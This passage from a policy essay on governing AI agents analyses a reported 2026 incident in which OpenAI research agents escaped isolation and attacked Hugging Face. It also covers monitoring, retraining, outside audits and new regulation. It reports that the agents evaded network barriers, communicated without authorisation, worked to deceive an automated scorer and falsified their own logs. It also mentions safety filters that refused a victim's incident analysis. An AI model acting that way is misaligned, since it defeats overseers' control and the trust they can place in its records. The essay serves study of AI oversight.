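Anthropic acted on the argument for wider permissions when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code, because users had tired of approval requests. OpenAI relies on a similar argument when it says the controls in its products would have caught the July attack.

The complete records that AI agents leave also help after an incident. Hugging Face fed more than 17,000 recorded events to AI analysis tools and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, whose safety filters refused to process the attack data, so it switched to a model that it could run on its own machines. (Filters meant to prevent misuse had slowed down the victim's own review.)

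Developers can also repeat an incident under different conditions. After the July attack, OpenAI ran its automated reviewer over recordings of the agents' actions and reported that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recording tested.

Retraining can take the place of punishment. An official who fears dismissal may hide mistakes or pander, but a developer can correct the agent itself, in every copy at once. OpenAI plans to add penalties for unsafe behaviour during training and to set thresholds at which it will interrupt a training run. Its own data show that retraining has limits. In one run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, agents communicated without authorisation about as often at the end as at the start, but serious cases rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the habit that retraining must now remove grew out of earlier training that rewarded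 agents for cooperating.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. It built this monitoring after it knew what to look for, so the claim is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch a new kind of incident. In June, an alert did reach the staff, and they let the test continue.

A new rule about alerts addresses that failure more directly. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about it is false. In June the test continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. The rule in effect replaces the burden of proof used for industrial chemicals with the one used for drugs, so a test should now stop unless somebody shows that it is harmless.

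### The case against

Kolt argues in *Governing AI Agents* that the usual remedies for unfaithful agents (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) may not work on systems that act very fast and make decisions people can't interpret. The July attack supports him on speed. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and that about 700 joined the attack. The investigators had some 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they call often unreliable.

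The investigators' account also shows that expecting a check can lead agents to try to deceive it. According to the agents' written reasoning, they expected the test's automated scorer to read their records and reject any answer they had reached by the wrong method. They had a shortcut to the right answers within hours but didn't use it for this reason. Many of them instead worked on ways to mislead the scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never included such a check.

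In the earlier example, an agent that expected a penalty strayed less from what the legislature wanted. In this case, the prospect of a check prevented a minor form of cheating but led to a far more harmful one. Review deters only an agent that sees no chance of deceiving the reviewer.

The agents also tried to alter their own records. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated contained small false passages. This weakens the case for relying on complete logs. A log is good evidence only if the agent can't write to it, just as a legislature learns little from an agency that edits its own audit.

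A good test result also may not carry over to other settings. OpenAI's models attacked outside systems far less often when given the instructions of a public product. But the intrusions happened in research settings, where developers keep running new models without those instructions.

Another problem is that legal sanctions fall on the developer, not the system. A fine can lead OpenAI to spend more on isolation, but an agent that is already running has no money or career to lose. The fine deters the agent only if the company then changes the agent's behavior, and the training methods for doing that are still unreliable. By contrast, the officials and contractors in the earlier examples feared audits themselves.

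However, the July attack is also evidence against relying on narrow permissions alone. OpenAI had forbidden the agents to use the internet and had built barriers to stop them, but the agents found previously unknown weaknesses in those barriers. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Software can make a forbidden action impossible only if it has no flaws that the agent can find. Monitoring is therefore a backup for narrow permissions as well as a possible substitute for them. It is most useful between an agent's first escape and its first serious harm, a period that lasted about three days in July.

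### What developers and governments chose

Since July OpenAI has both narrowed permissions and added checks. It now bars high-risk research agents from direct or indirect access to the internet, and uses two independent layers of network controls so that a flaw in one does not give an agent access. It is extending its monitoring of models' written reasoning and aims to cover every model that uses tools. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the attack. In September an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions again. According to Press Trust of India (September 2026), OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other tool use by its most capable models. OpenAI chose a pause, which is the narrowest permission, when it no longer trusted its other controls.

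In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default, relaxing control where the user can see and usually reverse a mistake. That month it also said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, which tightened control where a mistake could reach strangers.

Outside investigators could supply the knowledge that a regulator or court lacks. OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues work on its premises for six days and gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts, more access than outsiders usually get. But it also set the dates they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators write that they knew harsh findings might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again and that this affected some drafting decisions,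 though they stand by their conclusions. Inspectors who need a company's permission to return are in a position somewhat like that of Gujarat's auditors.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR itself wants investigators to have more access, so that they can run the models involved, interview staff and search training data for earlier incidents. A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called for investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as US crash investigators, required by law if companies refuse.

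In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded outside evaluators, and ANI (September 2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this. On September 29 six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. NDTV Profit (September 2026) described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. The Gujarat experiment suggests that audit reports will be too favorable if each company chooses and pays its own auditor. The reforms that worked in Gujarat would be cheap to add.

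Australia has gone further, at least in its plans. On November 10 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all the recommendations of a review of the Medicare incident. According to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, he plans to require reporting of misbehaviour by AI systems and to create an AI safety regulator that can evaluate models independently and impose significant penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome a reporting duty, and acknowledged that notifying victims was currently up to them. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the review only asks officials to consider reporting rules and creates no duty yet. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

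The review also recommended considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI system. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that police had opened no investigation of the Medicare incident because nobody had formally reported a crime. It adds that companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. This protection matters because OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion by searching its own records. Fining a company for every intrusion it discovers would give it a reason to search less, but excusing the harm entirely after a prompt report would give it less reason to prevent the harm. The law would therefore have to punish failure to report more heavily than the intrusion, while still penalising the intrusion.
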